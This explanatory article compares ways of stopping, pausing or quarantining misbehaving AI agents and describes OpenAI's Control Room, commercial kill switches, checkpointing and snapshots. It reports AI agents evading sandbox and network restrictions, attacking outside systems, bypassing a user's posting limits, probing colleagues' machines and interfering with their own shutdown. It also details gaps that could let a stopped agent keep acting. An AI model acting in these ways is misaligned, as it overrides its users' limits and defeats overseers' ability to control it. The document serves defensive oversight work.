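# Terminating, pausing or quarantining a misbehaving AI agent, and how to choose

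## What can be stopped in a running AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and continue from the results. This software, called the harness, builds the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and stores a record of the work. Agents write code, handle customer requests and run experiments, sometimes for hours without a person checking each step. When an agent misbehaves, its operator can end the run immediately (termination), halt it so that it can continue later (suspension), or remove its tools, credentials and network access while keeping its state for investigation (soft quarantine).

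In July 2026, during internal cyber-security tests at OpenAI, agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. On 16 October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes one of them as building ways to rapidly "block, contain, or terminate" what an agent is doing. Blocking, containing and terminating are different operations that act on different parts of the system.

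### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working directory and its permissions, and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a reply for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running the command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply, and a single turn can take hundreds of tool calls.

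The model only emits text, and another program turns some of that text into action. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) therefore classes the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output the surrounding system has to validate before executing it.

The model also keeps no memory from one call to the next. Codex resends the whole conversation history with every request, although it could let OpenAI's servers hold the earlier part. Bolin says this keeps each request self-contained and suits customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data. The agent looks like one continuous worker, but it is a growing transcript and a program that keeps sending it back to the model. The transcript is not always the full record, because once it passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

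A run's session state is everything it needs to continue: the transcript, the plan, pending calls, open files and the working environment. Where this state is stored affects how the run can be stopped. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service whose first version kept the session, the harness and the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model's code runs) in a single container. When the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then separated the three and stored the session as a log outside the harness. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. If a sandbox dies, the harness reports the failure to the model as an ordinary tool error, and the model can request a replacement. As a result, if an operator kills one component, the system may replace it.

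### Seven places to intervene

An operator can act on the model's output, the harness process, tool calls, credentials, network access, stored state and queued work. A message asking the model to stop changes none of these. Homeland Security Newswire likewise argues that such an instruction does little while the agent's tools still work.

Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November 2026, stops a research job from getting model output. Every job carries an ID, and the engine that runs the model checks with Control Room that the ID is still authorised before it fulfils a request. Once a person or a monitoring system decides to stop a job, the engine starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests. It also explains that the control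 applies to model requests because they pass through a small number of uniform paths, whereas research code is scattered and changes often. The job's own code keeps running throughout (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models*, 2026). Control Room therefore seems unable to stop a script that the model wrote and the job had already launched.

Stopping the harness halts the agent's loop. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, gives each session separate pause, resume and stop controls, which take effect at set points between actions. At each point, the agent's code waits if an operator has paused the session and exits with an error if an operator has stopped it. The designers chose this over forcibly killing a thread because killing one mid-action can leave shared data half changed. As a result, an action already under way finishes before a pause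 or stop takes effect.

An operator can put a gateway between the model's request and its execution that inspects each tool call and can refuse it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular likes this arrangement because it exposes odd behaviour, such as a sudden spike in calls or a string of permission denials. But a gateway governs only the calls that pass through it. Similarly, the sandbox that Codex describes to the model covers only the built-in shell tool, and Bolin points out that tools a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

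Credentials are the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of the agent's authority. Revoking them can work even when nobody has located the process that holds them, provided the other systems have not cached the old permission. Anthropic moved credentials out of the sandbox's reach because an attacker who tricked the model into reading them could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to those sessions. Sherlock also recommends credentials that expire automatically, so that no agent runs indefinitely.

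Cutting network access is cruder. The agent can still compute and change local files, but it can't reach any outside system. The October practices call for strict lists of permitted destinations and for routing all traffic through a monitored gateway, which also gives the operator one place to cut access.

Stored state and queued work outlast the run, so halting the agent's loop does not remove them. For stored state, which ranges from workspace files to long-term memory, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends freezing anything suspect and removing it from retrieval so that the agent does not load it again. For queued work, *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) classifies one agent's 143 tools: 72 leave no state, 5 leave state that lasts for the session, and 66 leave something that survives a reset of the agent's context. The count comes from a single session in a single environment,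 and the classification is open to dispute. For example, it lists running code as leaving no state, although code can write files or start background jobs. Whatever the exact numbers, such an agent has no live connection to cut when it is idle, only the work it has scheduled. Stopping the agent at midnight does not cancel a job it has scheduled for 6 a.m.

### Termination, suspension and soft quarantine

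The interventions differ in which of these places they affect and in what the operator plans to do next. Four questions are enough to tell them apart.

| | Can the model still compute? | Can the agent act? | Does its state survive? | Can it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | No | No new actions; work already handed to other systems may finish | Not necessarily, though logs often do | No; the operator does not intend to continue the run |
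| Suspension | No | No new actions; work already handed to other systems may finish | Yes, everything the run needs | Yes, from the same state |
| Soft quarantine | Either way, at the operator's choice | Not through tools, credentials or the network | Yes, for investigation | Only if the operator later restores its access |

Whether a terminated run can resume often depends more on rules than on physical possibility. In *enclawed* a stop is final because the software permits no transition out of the stopped state. In Anthropic's hosted service, the session log holds every model call, tool call and result, and according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, an entire run can be rebuilt from it at any point. Anyone who wants a terminated run there to stay terminated has to make sure that no person or program resumes the session.

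*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a clear example of suspension. OpenAI paused access to a model trained for very long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring access, it added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. This counts as suspension in the table because the session stays intact and continuing it is one of the expected outcomes.

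The first column is open under soft quarantine because taking away an agent's tools does not require switching off the model. A quarantined agent whose model still runs can keep producing text, which reaches whoever reads the session. "Cannot act" therefore has a narrower meaning here than for a suspended agent, which produces nothing.

Control Room shuts off the model's computation and leaves the rest of the job alone. OpenAI describes it as a means to "stop or pause a job". It does not fit into any single row because an operator could use it to build either a termination or a suspension.

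### The words in use

The terms are not standardized, so the same word can lead people to take different actions. The trade publication TechTarget lists "session quarantine", also called "soft pause", as a type of AI kill switch. The operator suspends a problematic thread or queue without crashing the agent, corrects the fault and lets the work resume. By the four questions this is suspension, and TechTarget does not mention revoking credentials. It uses "isolation" for cutting the agent off from networks and tools. An undated NHIMG training page describes something much closer to soft quarantine, in which the responder isolates the agent's runtime, cuts outbound tool access and network paths, revokes keys and tokens, and freezes prompts and execution traces as evidence. However, the page uses "quarantine" only for the first step of the sequence.

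The term "kill switch" is used even more loosely. According to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*, the security company's product terminates the running agent, blocks it from launching again on the chosen machines and cuts its access to the company network. ETV Bharat applies the term to Control Room, which does none of these things in that form. TechTarget also uses it for brief pauses. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them, but it specifies little about the mechanism. The survey of self-evolving agents prefers the term "containment", which it uses for measures ranging from pausing external calls to calling in a human reviewer.

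During an incident, one engineer told to "quarantine the agent" might pause the session and leave its keys valid, while another might revoke the keys and leave the model running. Someone buying or writing such a control is better off asking the four questions about it than relying on its name.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest precedent for stopping an agent is the red emergency-stop button on factory machinery, which TechTarget mentions. Soft quarantine comes from computer security. When a laptop shows signs of infection, a response team will often isolate the endpoint by cutting it off from the network but leaving it switched on, so that investigators can examine what is in memory and on disk. Soft quarantine treats an agent the same way. The October practices openly build on this tradition, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* names NIST's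 general guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, as one of their sources. The tradition doesn't fit perfectly, because in an ordinary security incident somebody attacks the system, whereas the new practices deal with an AI system that causes the trouble itself, without an instruction from its operator or an attacker.

A circuit breaker, an idea from software engineering, is code that monitors calls to a service, stops sending them after repeated failures, and later lets a few through to test whether the service has recovered. In an agent, it trips when a measurement such as spending or the rate of calls passes a limit. According to TechTarget, a breaker differs from a hard stop because it can halt just the malfunctioning part.

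In 2016, AI safety researchers Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked how to design a learning agent that would not learn to prevent or seek its own interruption, a property they called safe interruptibility. Their work concerned what repeated interruption might teach an agent during training, and it predates language-model agents with harnesses and tool calls. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) still cites it when calling for ways to stop single actions or whole runs and resume safely afterwards. Product designers today mostly put the switch where the model cannot reach it. TechTarget justifies this by claiming, without evidence, that an agent able to ignore a kill command will ignore it, but the possibility that an agent might do so is enough to justify the design.

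An intervention ladder orders the responses by severity, with rules for moving from one to the next. The graduated containment in *MI9* (2025) is one published version.

### A migration, forty steps in

Suppose a coding agent is 40 steps into migrating a company's database to a new structure when an alert fires. It has already altered 6 of the 10 tables, sent 40 emails to customers and written a note to its long-term memory, where later sessions will find it.

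Termination, suspension and soft quarantine would each stop the agent from altering the seventh table, but none would by itself restore the six already altered or recall an email. The company would be left with six tables in the new form and four in the old, and its applications may not work with the mixture. The security company Check Point warns in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* that shutting an agent down also halts its useful work and can leave a software migration unfinished. The session state holds the agent's transcript and plan, which record what it has changed and what it planned to do next. Whether they survive depends on which intervention the operator picks. The note is in a separate store, and the next session will load it unless somebody deals with it there, whatever happens to this session. When the alert fires, nobody yet knows whether the agent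 has done anything wrong.

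## Immediate termination

The bluntest response to the alert in the migration is to kill the agent. The company can end the agent's process, refuse it any further model output, revoke its credentials or block it from launching again, but each of these measures leaves something else running.

| Measure | What it stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the process | The agent's loop on that machine | Background scripts, work on other machines, requests that other systems have accepted |
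| Refusing model output | Any new decision by the model | The harness, and code it has already launched |
| Revoking credentials | New access to systems that check for revocation | Local work, open connections, tokens that some systems still accept |
| Blocking relaunch | New starts on the machines the block covers | The current run, and starts on other machines |

### Ending the process

A process is one running copy of a program. Operating systems generally offer two ways to end it. A request to stop gives the program time to save its files and close its connections, but the program can ignore it. A forced kill leaves no time for this cleanup, but the program cannot block it, so it is the safer choice for a misbehaving agent.

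A forced kill ends only the processes that the operator names. If the migration agent has launched a script to copy customer records, that script is a separate process and can keep running after the harness that started it is killed. Shutting down the whole container or virtual machine ends everything inside it, but an agent's parts often run on several machines. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness and the sandbox are separate, so killing the harness does not necessarily end a command already running in the sandbox.

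When an agent is killed, some of the tool calls it has sent will not yet have returned a result. If one of them was an email that the mail server had already accepted, the server will normally deliver it even though the agent is no longer running. The log then ends with a request and no result, so an investigator has to check the mail server to find out whether the message went out.

A request to the model can also keep running after it is cancelled. In *unexpected behavior in background responses api*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a customer describes starting a model request in the background and cancelling it within a second. The service listed the request as cancelled, but a few minutes later it listed it as completed and supplied the full response. This is one customer's report and doesn't establish how the service normally behaves. The behavior is still worth testing for, because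 a harness that collects late results could act on output from a request its operator thought had stopped. The harness should discard any result that arrives after its request was cancelled.

### Credentials that still work

Killing the process ends the agent's own use of its credentials, but they stay valid for any other program that holds a copy. A thorough kill therefore includes revoking the credentials, which can take time to work. Many services accept signed tokens with an expiry time. The receiving server verifies the signature without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid, so it may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. At one call every 2 seconds, a token with an hour left allows another 1,800 calls.

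Open connections cause a similar problem. Databases commonly check a password only when a program logs in, so if the company changes the migration agent's password while the agent is connected, the agent can keep altering tables until somebody closes the connection. The agent may also have created other keys, which can remain valid after the company revokes the original.

### Runs that restart themselves

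Some agents run on durable-execution systems, which prevent a crash from wiping out hours of work. The system writes each completed step to a database. Worker machines take steps from a queue and report back as they go. If a worker stops reporting for longer than a set time, the system treats it as failed and gives its work to another worker, which rebuilds the run from the database and continues after the last recorded step.

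Such a system cannot distinguish a worker that an operator has killed from one that has lost power, so killing the process triggers the recovery. If the migration agent were a durable run, it might be altering the seventh table from another machine a minute later, and killing it there would only move it to yet another machine.

The recovery can also repeat an action. Suppose the agent sends an email and the operator kills the worker before it records that step as complete. The next worker finds no record of the email and sends it again. Developers guard against this by attaching a unique key to each action, so that the receiving system can recognise and discard duplicates. Not every system supports such keys.

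To kill a durable run, the operator has to end it in the database that holds its progress, and then deal with the machines. Systems that support durable runs commonly offer both cancellation and termination. Cancellation notifies the run's own code, which can then clean up, while termination closes the run without involving that code. Cancellation leaves less mess, but it relies on code that may be part of the problem. The operator also has to look for other runs that this one started or scheduled, because they may have their own records and continue after it ends.

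### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI's Control Room sidesteps the search for processes, because it leaves the job's program alone and withholds the model's output. OpenAI announced it on 9 November 2026 and OpenAI says that it covers every research workload that draws on a model, including the runs that train and evaluate agents. The engine's check on a job's ID is one step in a longer sequence, which ETV Bharat sets out:

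1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, requests an ID and links the job to an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the ID. The code attaches this ID to every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks the ID with Control Room before it answers.
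4. On an order to stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped. The job's code can go on requesting output, but the engine refuses it from the next check onwards.

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one job may use several models on different engines, and that one engine may serve several jobs. Because the refusal is tied to the ID, every engine rejects the stopped job and continues to serve the others. OpenAI had used a much broader measure in the summer, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused its frontier models, the most capable ones, in research clusters for whole categories of run, including those that could execute code.

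A stopped job that restarts under its old ID would still get no output, but nothing in the sequence prevents the same code from registering again and receiving a new ID. The required safety case may give OpenAI a chance to refuse, but someone would have to withdraw the approval or reject the new registration.

The arrangement also depends on every engine performing the check, because an engine set up without it would answer a stopped job as usual. According to Diario TI, OpenAI runs continuous sweeps, some with agents and some with ordinary programs, to find engines that lack Control Room or have it switched off. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published an independent security assessment showing that it has closed every such route.

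Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines deny all requests until it is working again, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. An attacker who disabled it would therefore halt the research without freeing any job from its control, but an ordinary software fault would also halt every harmless job. At the time of the announcement, this protection covered all research jobs that use frontier models, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

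### What 35 seconds allows

OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds is a maximum, measured from when Control Room receives the order to when the job can make no further progress. The delay comes from a cache, which in a system like this normally means that an engine reuses a recent approval for a short time instead of requesting a new one for every call. If the order to stop arrives just after an approval, the engine can keep answering the job until that approval expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

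At one tool call every 2 seconds, an agent could make about 17 more calls in 35 seconds. The migration agent altered 6 tables in its first 40 steps. If each step is one call and the pace holds, it would alter another two or three tables in 17 calls. The number of calls depends on the agent's speed as much as on the delay, so a harness that allowed only one call every 10 seconds would cut it to 3. Even a few calls can do a lot of harm, since a single call can launch a script that emails every customer.

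The 35 seconds also exclude the time that people and monitors take to decide. OpenAI runs a monitor on all its frontier reinforcement-learning jobs, in which a model learns from rewards. The monitor is a second model that checks the first one's behaviour and can order a stop if it finds something serious enough. In September 2026 an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

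At the same illustrative pace of one call every 2 seconds, an agent could make 4,500 calls in two and a half hours, compared with 17 during the cache delay. Eliminating the cache delay would remove less than 0.5% of the total. Making the monitor's order take effect without a discussion would remove more. Control Room now provides a route for that order, although CIOL points out that OpenAI has not shown that the system would have prevented the earlier incidents.

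All the performance figures come from OpenAI, and Diario TI notes that nobody independent has validated them. CIOL reports that independent tests under different operating conditions are missing, as are the number of jobs OpenAI has stopped with Control Room and the number of false alerts that led to a stop. Without those two numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the system stops jobs too readily or too rarely. The figures also apply only to research. Raj reports that OpenAI serves customers from separate, more centralised infrastructure with its own means of taking a model offline, and Diario TI adds that OpenAI has not given a stopping time for that infrastructure.

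### Commercial kill switches

Most companies that use agents don't run the model themselves, so they can't block its output at the source. The security firm CrowdStrike offers these companies AI Kill Switch, which it launched on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors AI agents on a customer's laptops and servers. According to the launch announcement, an authorised administrator terminates the agent, blocks it from relaunching and cuts off network access, and the product records every action in an audit trail.

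CrowdStrike says that termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a central point through which a company routes its AI traffic, so at launch the product could stop an agent that sends its model requests through it. The product could not yet end an agent on the machine where it runs, and the announcement gives no date for that feature. CrowdStrike lists the relaunch block and the network cut-off without this limit.

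In a companion release, CrowdStrike (2026) criticises rival tools that monitor only the network. It argues that they can't stop an agent's actions, because the agent executes on the endpoint, and that they can't detect an agent whose model runs on the local machine. The same limit would seem to apply to CrowdStrike's termination feature while it works only at the gateway. An agent with a local model could lose its network access and still go on changing files on the laptop. The product already has some control over endpoints. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced settings that define which agents may run on a company's managed machines, but this is a different function from ending an agent that is already running.

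CrowdStrike's two November releases also differ on whether the relaunch block covers a chosen machine or group of machines, or the whole organisation. A buyer should find out which is right, because an agent blocked on one laptop may start on another. The launch announcement gives no maximum stopping time to compare with OpenAI's 35 seconds, and it does not cover what happens if the gateway fails.

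TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes similar products from several other companies. Straiker's product can suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline. JetStream Security's disables one agent without disrupting a company's other AI work. Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. TechRadar reports no tests of any of them. The vendors also have a commercial interest in the idea. In The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*, George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, calls enabling agents to work safely "a massive market opportunity" for his company.

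### The case for killing first

Killing the agent first makes sense because the company can roughly estimate what it will lose. In the migration, it loses the agent's unsaved work and is left with a database in two formats. If an agent with valid credentials keeps running, each further call may add to the damage, and the company can't estimate how much. When the alert fires, nobody knows whether the agent has made a simple mistake or is following an attacker's instructions. A kill is the right response to either, so the operator can act before finding out.

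A rule to terminate the agent on any serious alert also saves the time people spend deciding. In the September incident, the monitor and the reviewer were both quick, and almost all of the delay came afterward, while staff were unsure whether to stop the run. A standing rule would have settled that question in advance.

Termination is also easier to verify than a partial restriction. An operator who leaves the model running has to make sure they have closed every route by which it could act, and to keep watching it. Once a run has ended and can't restart, the operator only has to deal with what it left behind.

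Finally, an operator who enforces a kill from outside the agent does not need its cooperation. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reports tests in which some models interfered with their own shutdown, so the enforcement has to sit where the agent cannot reach it. Control Room meets this condition as long as the agent can't tamper with the engines or with Control Room itself. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, goes further and calls for kill switches built into the hardware as a precaution. He argues that today's safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware beneath it is secure and will work as it should, but he does not claim that anyone has lost the ability to switch a machine off.

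### What a kill costs

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that a kill switch solves the easier part of the problem. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares it to a brake, which "doesn’t tell you when to press it". He says the harder part is knowing which agent to stop, knowing it in time and proving afterwards what the agent did. Suspending or quarantining an agent also requires finding the right one in time, so that part of his objection is no reason to prefer them to killing it. The need for proof is a reason, because a forced kill can erase evidence that existed only in the agent's memory.

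Killing an agent also throws away any work it hasn't saved. After ten hours on a task, that may include a plan and partial results, and a replacement has to start again from whatever remains. Restarting is risky if the first agent has already acted on the outside world. A new migration agent with no record of the first one's progress might email the same 40 customers again or try to convert a table that is already in the new format. A kill can also interrupt a change partway through, which may leave the database in a worse state than if the change had been finished or never started.

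These losses matter more when alerts are often wrong. Suppose that nine in ten alerts are false and that each kill destroys ten hours of work. A company that kills on every alert then loses 90 hours of good work for each agent it was right to stop. That loss is worth accepting if the agent was about to delete the customer database, but not if it was about to misname a file. An engineer who knows that a kill will destroy a day's work also has a reason to wait and make sure the alert is right, while the agent keeps running.

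## Suspending an agent without losing its session

An operator who can suspend an agent has much less reason to hesitate over an alert. If the company pauses its migration agent and the alert proves false, the agent can resume from step 41 with its plan and transcript intact. How well this works depends on the method of pausing, because each takes effect at a different moment and saves a different part of the session.

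### A flag before each tool call

The simplest method is a flag, a stored value that the harness checks before it runs each tool call. While the flag is set, the harness holds the call.

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, offer a version of this for risky tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a developer can mark a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns a state from which it can resume. Once a person approves or rejects the request, the program continues the same run. If the review will take time, the program can store the state and resume from it later. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* adds that the approval mechanism covers the whole run, so if the main agent uses another agent as a tool, the nested agent's requests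 also come up for approval in the outer run.

These approvals apply only to tools that the developer chose in advance. To pause an agent because of an alert, the operator needs a flag that the harness checks before every call.

The flag takes effect at the next tool call, so an agent that makes a call every 2 seconds pauses after about 2 seconds. As with the controls in *enclawed*, an action already under way finishes first, so a 40-minute script would run to its end. The transcript and the pending call are preserved, and the files remain in place as long as the machine exists.

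### A checkpoint between steps

A checkpoint is a saved copy of session state from which a run can continue. LangChain's LangGraph framework represents an agent's work as a graph of nodes, each of which performs a step such as calling the model or running a tool. It saves a checkpoint after each round of nodes, with the messages, the intermediate results and the work due next (Wu, Li et al., 2026, *Safe to Resume?*). By default, the CrewAI framework saves only when a whole task is complete. An operator who waits for the next checkpoint loses no work but may have to wait through an entire task. Stopping sooner loses the record of everything since the last checkpoint, but doesn't undo actions the agent took in that time, such as sending emails.

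LangGraph also lets a developer pause a run in the middle of a node. LangChain says the run saves its state and waits indefinitely, but restarts the node from the beginning when it resumes, so any code in the node before the pause runs twice. If a node in the migration emails a customer and then pauses for approval to alter a table, resuming it sends the email again. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause or making them safe to repeat. It also warns that the pause works by raising an exception, the signal that programs use for errors, so a general error handler around that code will catch the exception and prevent the run from pausing.

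Checkpoints differ in what they leave out. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records but not the agent's files. The agents Cline and Hermes also save project files, but not the memory of running programs, and Hermes skips any file larger than 10 MB. Wu and colleagues tested these four systems and E2B, a service that saves a sandbox's files and memory together. They returned agents to a randomly chosen checkpoint in 1,735 runs. In 67% of the runs, though never with E2B, some internal state that later work relied on differed from what the agent had at the checkpoint.

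The tests sent agents back to an earlier point, so simply pausing an agent on a machine that stays up should avoid most of these mismatches. The mismatches can still occur if the company shuts the machine down during the review and later rebuilds it from a template, because the saved records will describe files that no longer exist.

### Freezing the process or the machine

An operator who can't wait for a step to finish can freeze the agent from outside. Linux can halt a group of processes almost immediately, without their cooperation, and later let them continue from the same instruction. The frozen processes exist only in the machine's memory, so a restart or a power cut destroys them. A snapshot avoids this by copying memory to disk.

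CRIU is a Linux tool that takes such copies of individual processes. By default it kills the processes once it has saved them. The manual calls the option to leave them running "pretty dangerous", because they can then delete files or change connections that the saved copy depends on, so CRIU can't guarantee a later restore. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* explains that, without special options, the tool won't save processes that hold file locks or have connections outside the group it is saving. Most hardware devices also prevent a save if the process is using them. So does an attached debugger, which means an investigator examining the agent with one has to detach it first. CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing* explains that saving work on a graphics processor also requires a vendor-specific plugin.

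A snapshot of a whole virtual machine avoids many of these refusals because it includes the operating system. According to E2B, pausing one of its sandboxes takes about 4 seconds per gibibyte of memory, and resuming it takes about 1 second. At that rate, an 8-gibibyte sandbox would take about half a minute to pause. The agent's code probably stops near the start of that half minute, since *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes E2B as pausing the virtual machine before copying it.

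Snapshots can be much faster if they record only what has changed. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that try many solutions and backtrack. In their own tests, a checkpoint took about 0.01 seconds on DeltaBox and 1.07 seconds on their installation of E2B. At DeltaBox's speed, a harness could save the full state after every step, which would give an operator a recent copy even if the pause went wrong.

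A pause can fail. E2B can reject a pause request and leave the sandbox running if the host machine is still finishing an earlier snapshot of the same sandbox. E2B advises customers to retry after a short wait or keep using the sandbox. That advice is sensible for a customer pausing to save money, but an operator facing a misbehaving agent has to confirm that the pause took effect and have another way to stop the agent.

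The operator also has to find out where the harness runs. Dong and colleagues note that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands keep their control logic outside the sandbox. Freezing the sandbox would halt commands inside it, but the harness could keep querying the model and perhaps use tools elsewhere.

| Method | When it takes effect | What it saves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Before the next tool call | Transcript, plan and pending call | Actions under way and background programs |
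| Checkpoint between steps | At the end of the current step | The framework's records and, in some systems, project files | Running programs and, in many systems, files |
| Freeze in memory | Almost immediately | The frozen processes, until the machine restarts | Anything outside the frozen group |
| Snapshot of a virtual machine | Almost immediately, if the service accepts the request | The machine's files and memory | A harness elsewhere and the far end of every connection |

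### Holding or releasing the machine

A frozen agent still occupies memory and may still hold database connections and locks. Freezing suits a review of a few minutes, because the operator has little to rebuild afterwards. Saving the agent's state to disk frees the machine for other work, which suits an overnight review, but it breaks connections. For example, pausing an E2B sandbox disconnects all clients of the services inside it, and they have to reconnect after it resumes.

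Cloud providers offer suspension mainly to save money, and some of their settings are wrong for containing an agent. AWS can suspend an idle MicroVM, a small virtual machine, and resume it when traffic returns. E2B has a similar option that wakes a paused sandbox when it receives a web request. With either setting on, a customer opening a web page could restart an agent that the operator had paused after an alert, so the operator has to turn automatic resumption off.

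Platforms also differ in how long they keep a suspended session. E2B keeps a paused sandbox until somebody deletes it, unless the customer sets a limit. AWS terminates a MicroVM after a maximum of eight hours, including the time it spends suspended. If an agent starts work at 4 p.m. and is suspended after an alert at 6 p.m., AWS will terminate it by midnight, before a reviewer arrives at 9 a.m. The limit on suspended time can be much shorter, as in an AWS example configuration that allows only five minutes.

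### What goes stale during a pause

Credentials can expire while the agent waits. If a token lasts an hour and the review takes two, the agent's first call after it resumes will fail. The harness can usually obtain a new token, but if it doesn't, a persistent agent may look for another way to get access. The machine's clock can cause a similar failure. A customer of the hosting company Fly.io reports in the forum thread *VMs booting with outdated system time after suspension* that the clock was behind after a suspension and signed requests failed until it caught up. The customer went back to stopping machines completely.

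Databases often lock a table while a program changes its structure, so if the company freezes the migration agent in the middle of such a change, applications that need the table may have to wait until the review ends. Many database servers eventually close a silent connection, undo the unfinished change and release the lock. The applications can then continue, but the agent may resume with a record of a change that the database has discarded. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises developers to check connections on machines started from a prepared image and re-establish them where necessary. A resumed agent needs the same check.

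The agent's plan can also go out of date during the pause. An engineer might restore one of the six altered tables from a backup to get an application working again, but the agent's transcript would still list that table as done. LangChain recommends that after a long pause a program reread prices, stock levels and policies before acting on them. Developers have to build this in themselves. Wu and colleagues reviewed 12 systems and found no general mechanism that checks every outside dependency when a run is restored. In 11% of their test runs, the checkpoint depended on something outside the agent that had changed.

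Part of the problem is the wording of the saved state. Across their runs, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". An instruction to use the data "as of now", for example, changes meaning over a weekend pause. Wu and colleagues recommend saving the actual time, version or object instead.

An operator can't count on the model to notice that things have changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models by changing the user's request partway through web tasks. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions, although they were explicitly told about the change. Agents may do worse when nobody tells them.

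If the operator gives the agent a new plan, leftover work from the old one can still cause trouble. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) argues that the server running the model must stop computing the old plan and withhold any undelivered output from it. The server can keep the processed context that both plans share instead of processing it again.

### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published an account of pausing a long-running internal model. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking it if it is forbidden and asking the user if it is sensitive. OpenAI found this inadequate for a model that can work by itself for hours, days or even weeks, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never approve. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve.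 In another, its user had told it to post results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to enforce this and published them publicly on GitHub. Someone reviewing the whole session can see an hour of repeated attempts, which may not be apparent from any one command.

The monitor that OpenAI added before restoring access reviews the model's whole sequence of actions so far for signs that it is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. The monitor pauses the session, and the user can continue after a false alarm. Because a mistaken pause interrupts the user but leaves the work intact, the monitor can act on weaker evidence than terminating the agent would require.

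To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It did not publish the number of replays or the share of actions caught. It also acknowledges that it could not reconstruct each environment exactly and that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour. A replay without an incident may therefore mean only that the model behaved differently.

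The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command to forcibly end every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out and never executed. In another, it tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Both caused little damage, but a rating based on what the model attempted might have been higher. OpenAI restored limited access after the tests and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

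The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI does not report the false-alarm rate or how long users take to respond. Both numbers matter to anyone who wants to copy the design, because they largely determine how much pauses delay work.

### When pausing stops being cheap

Saving an agent takes a few seconds and resuming it takes one, which is trivial compared with losing ten hours of work. Most of the delay in a pause comes from waiting for a person.

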